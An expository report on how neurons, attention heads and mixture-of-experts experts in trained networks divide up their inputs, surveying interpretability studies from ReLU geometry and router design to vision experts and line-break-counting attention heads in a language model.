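# How Neurons, Attention Heads and Experts in Trained Networks Divide Up Their Inputs

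## What it means for components to divide the inputs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training tunes on many examples. Large networks repeat a few kinds of parts thousands or millions of times. Engineers specify the parts and their connections, and training determines what each part computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, have long asked whether these parts divide up the inputs, with one responding to French and another to computer code, for example, or one to the left of an image and another to the right.

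If a part of a network serves a single kind of input, an auditor knows where to look for the related behavior and may be able to remove the part with little harm elsewhere. Inspecting parts one at a time yields much less when every part contributes to everything. Early work supports both pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the idea of concepts spread over many units to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 1986. It also cites studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

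### Neurons, attention heads and hidden states

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Many image models do the same for patches, which are small squares of the picture. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds two updates to the hidden state, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026, *The Expert Strikes Back*).

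Attention heads produce the attention update. Each head gathers information from other positions in the input, weighted by learned relevance. The feed-forward network consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The simplest choice is the ReLU, relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Many current language models instead use SwiGLU, which applies a smooth nonlinear function to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by another. A SwiGLU neuron's output is seldom exactly zero, so deciding whether the neuron is active requires a threshold.

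### Experts and the router

A dense model uses all its parameters on every input. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network in some or all layers with several parallel networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Robert Jacobs and colleagues formalized the idea in 1991 as a way to give separate sub-tasks to separate networks. Today the main attraction is saving computation, since a model can hold many parameters and use few at a time. Of the models that Herbst and colleagues compared, Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of its experts on each token and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs about 6%.

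A small learned map, the router, picks the experts. Older papers call it the gating network. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, write out the usual "top-k" version, which takes a hidden state h through four steps:

1. The router gives each expert i a score, zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where wᵢ and bᵢ are learned.
2. The layer keeps the set S of the k experts with the highest scores.
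3. Each expert in S gets a weight, gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over the experts j in S.
4. The output is y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over S, where Eᵢ(h) is what expert i computes from h.

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Only the top two run, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Some models compute the weights over all the experts before discarding any, and *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives this form. The same two experts then run with weights of 0.64 and 0.24. Most designers also add load balancing during training, because a router without it tends to send nearly all inputs to a few experts.

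In this report, *components* are units that an investigator can inspect or remove, including neurons, attention heads and experts. An expert is a group of neurons, so a model can divide its inputs among experts but not among neurons, or the reverse.

### Every network cuts up its inputs

For a ReLU neuron, the inputs where the weighted sum equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a point for one input, a line for two and a plane for three. The neuron is active on one side of it and outputs zero on the other. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a drawing of a network with two inputs and three first-layer neurons, whose three lines cut the plane into seven regions. A single neuron in the next layer adds a border that bends wherever it crosses one of those lines, because a first-layer neuron switches on or off there. In the drawing, this border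 splits six of the seven regions in two, making thirteen. Inside each region the whole network reduces to one linear formula plus a constant, and crossing a border switches one neuron on or off.

Routers divide the space of hidden states in a similar way. Su and colleagues show that when the router selects one expert at a time (k = 1), each expert receives one convex cell, a region without dents. With three experts and k = 2, expert 1 is active with expert 2 in one region and with expert 3 in another. Both regions are convex, but their union is not. With eight experts and k = 2, there are 28 possible pairs, and each expert belongs to seven of them.

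A network with random, untrained weights has such regions too, so their existence doesn't show a division of labor. A division of labor also requires that a component serve some regions and be idle or unimportant in others. The division is spatial if components cover different positions or different ranges of a quantity, and a domain division if they cover different topics, languages, data types or clusters of inputs.

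### The same function with and without a division

The absolute value |x| is about the simplest function on which to see the difference. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) uses it as an example of a function with exactly two linear regions. On the interval from −10 to 10, two small networks compute it perfectly:

- the split network, relu(x) + relu(−x)
- the offset network, 10 − relu(x + 10) + 2 relu(x)

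In the split network each neuron covers half the line and is silent on the other half. In the offset network, relu(x + 10) is active across the whole interval. It produces the falling slope on the left, and on the right relu(x) has to overpower it to make the slope rise. At x = 5, for instance, the offset network computes 10 − 15 + 10 = 5. Setting one neuron's output to zero gives these average errors:

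| Network | Neuron removed | Average error, x below 0 | Average error, x above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | relu(−x) | 5 | 0 |
| Split | relu(x) | 0 | 5 |
| Offset | relu(x + 10) | 5 | 15 |
| Offset | relu(x) | 0 | 10 |

Removing relu(x + 10) changes the output everywhere, and most of all for positive x, where a reader might expect from the formula that relu(x) produces the output. The two networks give the same outputs for all inputs between −10 and 10.

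Whether training finds the split network or the offset network depends on the procedure. Many procedures include weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, calculate how much each neuron adds to such a penalty. If w is the neuron's incoming weight, b its bias and a its outgoing weight, it adds |a|√(w² + b²) when the incoming and outgoing weights are balanced to minimize the penalty. The total is 2 for the split network and about 12 for the offset network, even if the constant 10 is not penalized, because relu(x + 10) needs a large bias. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the solutions that minimize the penalized error approach the smallest parameters that fit equally well. Weight decay thus favors the split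 network over the offset one.

It does so because the split network has a low penalty, but a network with a low penalty need not divide its inputs among neurons. Boursier and Flammarion also allow an unpenalized linear term that bypasses the neurons. With that term, −x + 2 relu(x) computes |x| with the same penalty of 2 but only one neuron, so there is no second neuron to divide the inputs with.

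The two networks in the example differ outside the interval. To the left of −10, the offset network stays flat at 10 while |x| keeps rising. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that when the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there are whole ranges of parameter settings for which the function, if known everywhere, determines the parameters up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. The paper also constructs networks whose parameters can vary without changing the function, even though no neuron can be removed. An auditor knows a model's behavior only on a finite sample, which is less information than the proof assumes.

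Trained networks that perform the same task can also differ in how many units carry the answer. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small recurrent networks that learned to report, with 100% accuracy, whether the number of ones so far in a binary sequence was odd or even. The experimenters looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer by swapping in those units' values from a different input and checking whether the output changed to match. At a success threshold of 90%, two units were enough in ten networks, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

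If two experts give similar predictions where both run, an error in one can offset an error in the other, and the mixture stays accurate. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in recovering individual experts from data, using an idealized model with a small, known number of experts. For eight experts that all run on every input, halving the gap between the most similar pair multiplies the bound by 2¹⁴, or 16,384. With two active experts the factor is 4, counting only the regions of input where those experts run, and with one active expert the bound does not depend on the gap. These are upper bounds that nobody has yet shown to be tight, but they suggest that errors in different experts are less able to offset each other in models that run few experts at a time.

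### Purity, coverage and lift

Three ratios describe how strongly a component favors a domain. For example, suppose a sample of 10,000 tokens has 1,000 tokens of computer code and 9,000 of prose, and an expert receives 500 of each.

| Domain | Tokens in the sample | Tokens sent to the expert | Purity | Coverage | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Prose | 9,000 | 500 | 50% | 5.6% | 0.56 |

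Purity is the share of the component's inputs that come from the domain. Coverage is the share of the domain's inputs that the component handles. Lift is purity divided by the domain's share of all inputs, here 50% divided by 10%, or 5. A lift of 1 means the domain is as common among the component's inputs as it is among all inputs.

This expert is five times as likely to receive a code token as its share of the traffic would predict, but half of the tokens it receives are prose, and half of the code tokens go to other experts. Calling it "the code expert" would therefore be a mistake. Removing it to take away the model's coding ability would disturb 500 tokens of prose and leave half of the code tokens untouched.

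Lift also cannot exceed one divided by the domain's share of the sample, so code that makes up 10% of a sample can reach a lift of 10, while a domain that makes up half of it can reach only 2. Rare domains can therefore produce the highest lifts. Coverage depends on how many experts run on each token. In a layer that runs two of its eight experts on each token, even routing gives each expert 25% of every domain's tokens, and the eight coverages for a domain add up to 200%.

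### Routing, activation, weights and ablation

Those ratios need a count of which inputs a component "handles", and researchers count in different ways. The most direct count for an MoE model is the routing record, which lists the experts that ran on each token. It is exact and easy to collect, but it exists only for experts, since neurons and attention heads have no router. It also overstates involvement because, as Herbst and colleagues point out, an expert may run on a token and still output a vector close to zero. And tokens that share an expert need not have much in common. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) studied five models and found that tokens with similar hidden states get similar router scores, which must happen when the router is a linear map, but that tokens with very different hidden states sometimes get similar scores too.

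Activation measures how strongly a neuron, head or expert responds, but not how the rest of the network uses that response. In the offset network, relu(x + 10) reaches its largest value on the interval, 20, at x = 10, but the other neuron's contribution cancels all of it.

An investigator can also read the weights without running the model. A neuron's incoming weights show which direction in the input it responds to, and its outgoing weights show what it adds to the result. The size of these weights is a poor guide, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves its contribution to the result unchanged. Their direction can also mislead about which inputs activate the neuron. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks without routers on data from 25 clusters.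 In networks with GELU neurons, a smooth relative of the ReLU, 78% of the active neurons had weights closely aligned with a single cluster. Only 46% of those aligned neurons drew more than half of their activation energy (the average squared response) from that cluster.

Ablation, which removes or silences a component to see what changes, comes closest to what an auditor wants to know. But if two components can do the same job, removing either one may change little, even though removing both would break the behavior. The reverse test, which looks for a set of components that can reproduce a behavior on their own, has a similar problem because more than one set can pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several different circuits within one network that each replicate its behavior without error.

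The result of an intervention also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compares the experts that routers selected with substitutes that carry a similar load. For experts ranked below the top one, all 39 comparisons went against the router's selection when the substitution changed the token's whole set of experts, but all 39 favored it when the higher-ranked experts stayed in place. An ablation result is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what stayed fixed.

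Agreement between methods is stronger evidence than the result of any one method. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used two methods to study experts small enough that each can write in only one direction. It analyzed output weights and identified 15% of the experts as specialists in categories such as time, geography or finance. It then intervened on single experts and confirmed that which expert is used affects the model's output.

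### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

All these measurements are harder to interpret when a component does several unrelated things. Researchers often describe a hidden state as a sum of features, each a direction in the vector space that represents some property of the input. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) defines superposition as a model representing more features than its hidden state has dimensions.

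Three features can share a plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one is present, at strength 1, measuring along each of the other two directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU correctly turns into zero. When two are present, both at strength 1, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together, which is true of most properties of text.

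A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Superposition is a common cause of polysemantic neurons but not the only one. Chaudhari and colleagues note that features can be fully separate from one another and still not line up with individual neurons. Polysemanticity matters for division by domain because a component may respond quite precisely to each of a few narrow things and still have low purity for every broad topic. Lasy and colleagues argue that experts respond to mixtures of this kind.

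Researchers usually separate features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on a model's hidden states. In the version that Lasy and colleagues use, an encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers and keeps only the few largest. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from those few, and training reduces the squared difference between the original and the copy. Many of the entries match a recognizable concept. Barez and colleagues catalogue the method's known faults: some entries never activate, some duplicate one another, some split a single concept into pieces, and retraining from a different random start can produce a different set. A description of an expert in terms of these features can therefore change with the autoencoder even if the expert does not.

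## Dividing images by position and by content

Moving an object around an image doesn't change what it is, so an experimenter can test the same network for both spatial division and domain division. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) did this in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They placed each digit in a 36 × 36 pixel frame, shifted it at random by up to 4 pixels horizontally and vertically, and trained a small network to name it. Each digit could land in any of 81 positions (9 × 9), and its position was unrelated to its class.

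### Position in one layer, digit class in the next

The network has two layers of four experts, and each layer has its own gating network. For an image x, it computes:

1. u = Σ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x), summed over the four first-layer experts
2. v = Σ hⱼ(u) eⱼ(u), summed over the four second-layer experts
3. output = softmax(Wv + b)

Each expert is one layer of ReLU neurons, fᵢ(x) = max(0, Aᵢx + aᵢ), with learned Aᵢ and aᵢ. The gating weights gᵢ and hⱼ sum to 1 within each layer, and the softmax turns the final scores into probabilities for the ten digits. Unlike in a top-k layer, all the experts run on every image, and the gating weights only adjust how much each one contributes. During most of training, a cap on each expert's running total of gating weight kept a few experts from receiving most of the weight.

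Eigen and colleagues then averaged the gating weights over images, once for each of the 81 positions and once for each digit class. In the first layer, the weights depended on the digit's position and hardly at all on its class, while in the second layer the reverse was true. Each of the 16 pairings of a first-layer and a second-layer expert therefore handled its own kind of image, such as a few digit classes in one part of the frame. Digits that are easy to confuse, like 3 and 5, tended to share a second-layer expert.

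The first layer probably divided the shifted digits by position because each of its experts applies fixed weights to fixed pixels. A 7 near the left edge and the same 7 eight pixels further right cover largely different pixels, so weights that work well for one work badly for the other. Four experts can each learn weights for a different part of the frame, which leaves the digit itself as the main difference for the second layer to divide by. When the same researchers trained an ordinary single-layer mixture on unshifted digits, its experts divided them by class, which supports this explanation. However, that mixture also had five smaller experts, so the shifts were not the only difference.

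The division did little to improve accuracy. The table compares each network's error rate on the test images with the error rates of a version with only one second-layer expert and a dense network with as many parameters as the full mixture.

| Neurons per expert, first and second layer | One second-layer expert | Four second-layer experts | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1.33% | 1.42% | 1.30% |
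| 100 and 20, larger second gating network | 1.58% | 1.50% | 1.41% |
| 100 and 20, smaller second gating network | 1.41% | 1.39% | 1.40% |
| 50 and 20 | 1.63% | 1.77% | 1.67% |

The full mixture did worse than the version with a single second-layer expert at two of the four sizes, which Eigen and colleagues attributed to overfitting. The first-layer experts made more difference. In a network without a second layer of experts, the error was 1.72% with four first-layer experts and 2.86% with one, although four experts also have four times as many neurons.

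Eigen and colleagues also tested the same design on recordings of single speech sounds, with four experts in the first layer and sixteen in the second. The network used all the combinations of experts, and the choice of second-layer expert depended little on the choice in the first layer. Each combination appeared to handle a distinct part of the data, but they found these parts harder to interpret than the digits. In both experiments, the evidence comes from the gating weights. They did not remove an expert to see whether the network would fail on one part of the frame or on one group of digits.

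Later image models also divide by class mainly in their last layers. In *ViMoE*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2024) put eight experts into each of the twelve layers of a vision transformer, plus a shared expert that runs on every image. The router in each layer sent the whole image to one of the eight. In the last two layers, images of one class mostly went to the same expert, while in the earliest layers they were spread across experts. When Han and colleagues kept experts only in the last two layers, accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 84.2%, compared with 84.3% with experts in all twelve. They concluded that the early experts largely duplicate one another. The accuracy figures show that the early experts can be removed with little loss, but those experts could still divide images by something other than class, because Han and colleagues charted routing only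 by class. The first layer of the digit network would also look undivided on such a chart.

Position and class are harder to separate in ordinary photographs. In a street scene, road usually fills the bottom of the picture and sky the top. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation*, cut street scenes into a three-by-three grid and routed each piece to two of eight experts. They found that experts in larger networks favored particular classes more clearly than those in the smallest network, and that the result depended on the load-balancing method. But an expert that receives mostly road may have specialized in road or in the lower part of the picture, and counting its inputs by class does not show which.

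### Object categories or visual form

Even where experts divide images by content, the division may not match human categories. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained a network to compress sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils and used experts to redraw them. When the network learned its own routing, its best reconstruction error was about 15.7, with seven experts. When the category labels determined the routing, with one expert for each category, the error was 16.6. Because the number of experts also differed, the routing may not explain the whole gap. The learned routing did depart from the labels, however, by sending cats drawn as a face alone to the expert that drew faces.

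A version with 23 active experts had separate ones for horizontal, vertical and slanted pencils. This is a spatial division within a domain division, because each expert covers part of the range of pencil angles. To test why narrower subsets help, Nikolic and colleagues trained a single expert either on one category or on the same number of sketches from all five. Its average error was 18.4 with one category and 24.0 with all five. Splitting the sketches too finely can hurt, because each expert then has fewer to learn from. About half the experts the researchers provided never became active.

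The images that reach an expert can also differ from those it responds to most, and *Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) measured the two separately. Its models are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Three blocks of layers process every image, and a router then sends it to two of the model's 4, 8 or 16 experts. All the models have about 46 million parameters, so models with more experts have smaller ones. Training on 100,000 unlabeled photographs rewarded each model for giving similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph (cropped, recolored or blurred, for example) and different outputs for different photographs.

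Judging by the routing, the experts seemed to specialize in object categories. Individual experts received mostly animals or mostly inanimate objects, and the images with an expert's highest router scores often came from one category, such as trucks, birds or planes. Tangtartharakul and Storrs then bypassed the router, forced every image through every expert and measured the strength of each response by the length of the output vector. They first used test images from the same source as the training photographs, then THINGS, a set of 26,107 images covering 1,854 kinds of object. One expert responded most strongly to deer in the first set. In THINGS, it responded most strongly to grainy, finely detailed images, whatever they showed, and the deer photographs also had that texture.

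THINGS also includes scores for each kind of object on 66 properties, such as "animal-related", "metallic" or "long/thin", which its creators derived from millions of human similarity judgments. Tangtartharakul and Storrs used these property scores to predict both the router's score for an image and the strength of the expert's response. In the four-expert model, the properties explained 42% to 54% of the variance in router scores. For one expert, "animal-related" best predicted the router score, but the best predictors of the expert's response were "fine-grained pattern" and "repetitive/spiky", followed by "animal-related". For another expert, "animal-related" best predicted both. So labels based on routing were misleading for some experts and reasonable for others.

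Texture and shape are also incomplete labels. The 66 properties explained only 13% to 20% of the variance in response strength, so most of what drives these responses is still unidentified. The experiment also forced images through experts, including many images that the router would never send there. The deer expert might respond strongly to a grainy photograph of a carpet without influencing how the model handles carpets. The experiment did not include an ablation to test this.

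Dividing images among experts does little to confine information about a category to the experts that usually receive it. In a further test, Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained simple classifiers to distinguish pairs of categories using the output of a single expert. The classifiers did about equally well with each of the four experts, even on categories that the router mostly sent to other experts. For example, an expert that receives mostly vehicles can still produce outputs that distinguish a cat from a dog.

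To test whether the division recurs, the researchers trained ten models of each size from different random starting weights. For every expert, they computed how far apart its outputs were for each pair of the 1,854 objects, then grouped experts with similar patterns of distances. Two groups fitted best at every size. Experts in one group responded to animate, organic and irregularly textured things, and experts in the other responded to artificial objects with geometric shapes. The same split appeared with eight and sixteen experts, where the router does not keep choosing the same pairs, which suggests that the split is not just a by-product of running two experts at a time out of four.

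The finer divisions were less stable, even within one model. Two copies of the same photograph, altered by cropping or a change of color, went to the same pair of experts 79% of the time with four experts, 58% with eight and 45% with sixteen. These rates are far above chance (17%, 4% and 1%), but they show that the choice of experts often depends on more than the subject of the photograph. The split between animate and inanimate things is therefore the best-supported domain division in these models, and any narrower label for an expert needs testing on more than one version of each image.

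### Attention heads that crowd the center

An attention head runs on every image, but it can specialize in one part of the frame by consistently giving the patches there more weight. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, looked for this in vision transformers they had trained with DINOv2, a widely used method that needs no labels. When they averaged each last-layer head's attention over the ImageNet validation images, most of the 16 heads concentrated near the center, where photographers tend to put the main object. On a single image, the heads attended to different content, so they divided images somewhat by content but little by position.

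DINOv2 trains a network, the student, to match the output of a second copy, the teacher, when the two receive different views of an image. Nozawa and colleagues added two training penalties, or losses, that tie groups of heads to regions. For each image x, the procedure draws a random box. The *inside-focus loss* then works as follows:

1. The teacher receives only the part of the image inside the box.
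2. The student receives the whole image, but keeps only the five last-layer heads that attend most to the box. It sets the other eleven to zero and multiplies the remaining five by 16/5 to make up for them.
3. The loss is −Σ P(teacher, crop) log P(student, x), averaged over the images in a batch. The sum runs over the entries of the two outputs, and the loss is smallest when they agree.

The *outside-focus loss* has the same form with the regions reversed. The teacher receives the image with the box masked out, and the student keeps the five heads that attend most to the area outside the box. In the combined version, each new loss has a weight of 0.05, and the weight of the main DINOv2 loss drops from 1 to 0.9.

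Neither loss assigns a region to any head. A likely reason the heads spread out is that a head with a slight bias toward the left will often be among the five for boxes on the left, and training on those boxes strengthens the bias. The drawback is that nobody can know before training which head will cover which region.

To measure the effect, Nozawa and colleagues averaged the heads' attention maps for an image, marked every patch above the mean as part of the object, and compared the result with outlines drawn by people. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area shared by the marked and true regions divided by the total area they cover. They also tested classification by comparing each image with its nearest neighbors in the training set and, separately, by training a linear classifier on the model's outputs.

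| Training losses | Segmentation, mIoU | Nearest-neighbor accuracy | Linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone | 63.67 | 81.7% | 82.6% |
| With inside-focus loss | 63.93 | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| With outside-focus loss | 63.65 | 79.7% | 81.7% |
| With both | 67.29 | 80.3% | 81.8% |

Either loss alone barely changed the segmentation score, because accuracy rose in some areas and fell in others, and the changes cancelled out. The inside-focus loss improved accuracy near the edges and reduced it in the center, while the outside-focus loss improved it in a ring around the center. Using both losses kept these gains and removed most of the drop in the center. This pattern depends on the architecture. In a transformer without registers (extra tokens that keep stray peaks out of the attention maps), each loss helped on its own, and the two together raised the score from 51.94 to 65.77.

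Each head also came to cover a smaller area of the image, while the heads together covered about as much as before. Nozawa and colleagues measured how widely attention spreads by computing its entropy, scaled so that perfectly even attention scores 1. The average for single heads fell from 0.88 to 0.75, while the entropy of all the heads' attention combined stayed at about 0.92.

This is good evidence of a spatial division by activation, but the gain in segmentation is weaker evidence about the model as a whole, because the test reads the attention maps directly and the new losses reshape those maps. When Nozawa and colleagues instead trained a linear layer to segment images from the model's outputs, the version with both losses did slightly better on one of three datasets and slightly worse on the other two. The attention maps also improved less in a smaller model, from 68.32 to 69.33, and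 the new losses nearly doubled the main model's training time.

Classification may have suffered because ImageNet gives each photograph one label, usually for an object near the center, so heads that attend to the edges contribute less. Applying the head selection two layers earlier recovered about half of the drop. Nearest-neighbor accuracy rose to 81.0% and the segmentation score to 67.85, perhaps because the later layers could combine the separate heads' outputs. The researchers suggest that users could switch off individual heads to change what a model attends to, but have not tried it.

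### Units that repel one another

The extra losses in that experiment push heads towards different regions, but in some networks ordinary training is enough to keep units apart. *'Place-cell' emergence and learning of invariant data with restricted Boltzmann machines* (Harsh, Tubiana and colleagues, 2020) shows this in a setting simple enough to analyse mathematically. A restricted Boltzmann machine is an older kind of network that learns which patterns are probable in its data. It has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, each connected by a weight to every visible unit.

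The data were rings of 100 sites, each with the value +1 or −1. Neighboring sites tended to agree, and the correlation between two sites fell with their distance d as exp(−d/ξ), where ξ was about 3.7 sites in the main experiments. After training, the weights of a machine with a single hidden unit formed one peak and were close to zero elsewhere, although no place on the ring was special. Equal weights would only measure the average of the whole ring, which is always near zero and carries almost no information about the pattern. A very narrow peak would pick up too much noise from individual sites. The peak's width was proportional to ξ, the distance over which sites agree.

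With three hidden units, the peaks had about the same width and settled at roughly equal distances around the ring. With 25 or 100 units they covered the whole ring, and they became narrower when there were too many to fit side by side. Harsh and colleagues derived the reason for weak correlations and plentiful data. If wᵢ is one unit's weight at site i and uᵢ is a second unit's weight there, then wᵢ changes during training at a rate proportional to

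wᵢ₋₁ + wᵢ₊₁ − wᵢ Σ wₖ² − uᵢ Σ wₖuₖ

where both sums run over all the sites k other than i, after rescaling the weights and collecting terms. The first two terms make neighboring weights grow together. The third holds each weight back in proportion to the squares of all the others, so the largest weight meets the least resistance and a peak forms. The last term produces the repulsion. Its sum is large when the two units have their peaks in the same place, and it then shrinks the first unit's weights where the second unit's are strong. Once the peaks are about one width apart, the sum is close to zero and the repulsion stops. Two units with plenty of room can therefore stay at almost any distance beyond that.

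The position of each peak depends on the starting weights and small irregularities in the data, and it does not last. When Harsh and colleagues continued training long after the model had stopped improving, single peaks drifted around the ring, and three peaks drifted together, staying spaced apart. A map of which unit covers which sites would therefore become outdated with further training, even though the model's performance stayed the same.

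The division also needs enough data. With too few samples, the weights fitted noise and formed no peak. In a second experiment, each site held one of ten directions instead of +1 or −1, so a hidden unit could specialize by direction as well as by position. With about 12,500 to 50,000 samples, a unit favored certain directions but covered the whole ring. With more than 50,000, it also settled on one part of the ring.

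## Heads and neurons that each cover part of a range or a board

The sites on the ring were part of the input, so a hidden unit could cover some of them just by having large weights there. Language models also track positions that their input doesn't contain. In text with a fixed line width, for example, a model that predicts the next token also has to predict the line breaks, but tokens vary in length and the input doesn't include their character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

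### How a language model finds the end of a line

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability. In one test prompt, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including the space before it and the period after it, so the model should predict a line break.

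To see how the model stores the count, the researchers averaged its hidden states over all tokens with the same number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages lie along a curve that twists like a helix, and six directions capture 95% of the variation among them. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, yielded ten features that cover this curve in overlapping stretches. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and later features cover wider ranges. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where in the overlap the count lies. Ten on/off features with separate ranges could only narrow the count to a block of about 15 characters.

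These features describe the contents of the hidden state. The components that compare the count with the line width are attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. Each works as follows:

1. The newline token that ended the previous line has a hidden state that encodes the line width, k. The head multiplies this hidden state by its key matrix.
2. The current token has a hidden state that encodes the count so far, i. The head multiplies this one by its query matrix.
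3. The dot product of the two results (the sum of the products of matching entries) determines how much the current token attends to the newline.
4. The matrices rotate the curve of counts against the curve of widths, so that the dot product is largest when k = i + ε, where ε is a fixed offset.

With an offset of 5, a head would attend most strongly to the newline at character 45 of a 50-character line and at character 75 of an 80-character line. This works only because the curves have more than one dimension. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps rising along the line instead of peaking near the end.

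Boundary heads usually come in sets of about three, with a different offset for each head. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely, the heads' outputs changed most over these ranges:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining in the line |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
| Head 2 | 5–15 |

Head 0 produces similar outputs with 5 characters remaining and with 17, so a model with only this head could not determine whether a ten-character word fits. A second head solves this problem. Suppose head 0 adds 3 along one direction of the hidden state in both cases. Head 1 uses another direction, adding 1 when 5 characters remain and 4 when 17 remain. The totals are (3, 1) and (3, 4), which later layers can distinguish. In the real model, each of the three heads' outputs varies along almost a straight line, while their sum traces a curve in a plane, with the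 counts evenly spaced along it.

Later layers hold the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, it had a 91% chance of ranking a position that needed a line break above one that didn't.

The character count also comes from several heads. In layer 0, the first layer, a counting head attends to the last newline for the first s tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens. A typical token has about four characters, so the head's output indicates a count of about 4s while it attends to the newline and about 4(s + r) once the newline is out of range. The head also adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. A head with s = 4 and r = 8 would mainly distinguish counts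 near 16 from counts near 48. Other heads switch at other points, and five layer-0 heads together predict the count with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.93. Eleven heads over the first two layers reach 0.97, because the second layer's heads refine the first layer's estimate.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these quantities. Removing the character-count directions from an early layer had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a newline, and the same was true of the directions for characters remaining. Replacing the stored count in the "aluminum" prompt with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. These interventions acted on the heads' combined output, so they don't show how much worse the model would do without any single head.

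Some counting heads attend to the characters @@ as well as to newlines, probably because @@ marks a place to start counting in records of changes to computer code. In another experiment, inserting @@ into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that distracted the heads more tended to disrupt the prediction more. The heads' attention to @@ also shows that "counts characters since the last newline" is an incomplete label for them.

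### One owner for each region, or overlapping coverage

A partition and overlapping coverage can look alike on a chart of which component responds where. In a partition, only one component handles each region of the input. If x lies in region i, the output is fᵢ(x), and removing component i spoils the results only in that region. The split network for |x| works this way. With overlapping coverage, the output is D(h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)), where hᵢ(x) is what component i contributes and D is whatever later layers compute from the sum. Removing one component changes the sum wherever its contribution was not zero.

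The boundary heads overlap in coverage, although their responses peak at different distances from the end of the line. Labelling head 1 "the head for 10 to 20 characters" would be incomplete, because its weak output at 5 characters helps later layers distinguish 5 from 17. Without head 1, the model could mistake either count for the other. A low response can therefore be as informative as a high one, and the range where a component responds most is a poor guide to the range where it is needed.

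### Line breaks and other ordered quantities in open models

Several groups have since looked for the same structure in models with public weights. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking test on the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Several of the modern models predicted line breaks reliably, but even the largest GPT-2 was weak, so size alone does not produce the ability. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar ablation that removed a helix-shaped part of the count at layer 5. The line-breaking error changed little in the usual range of line widths but grew as the lines got wider.

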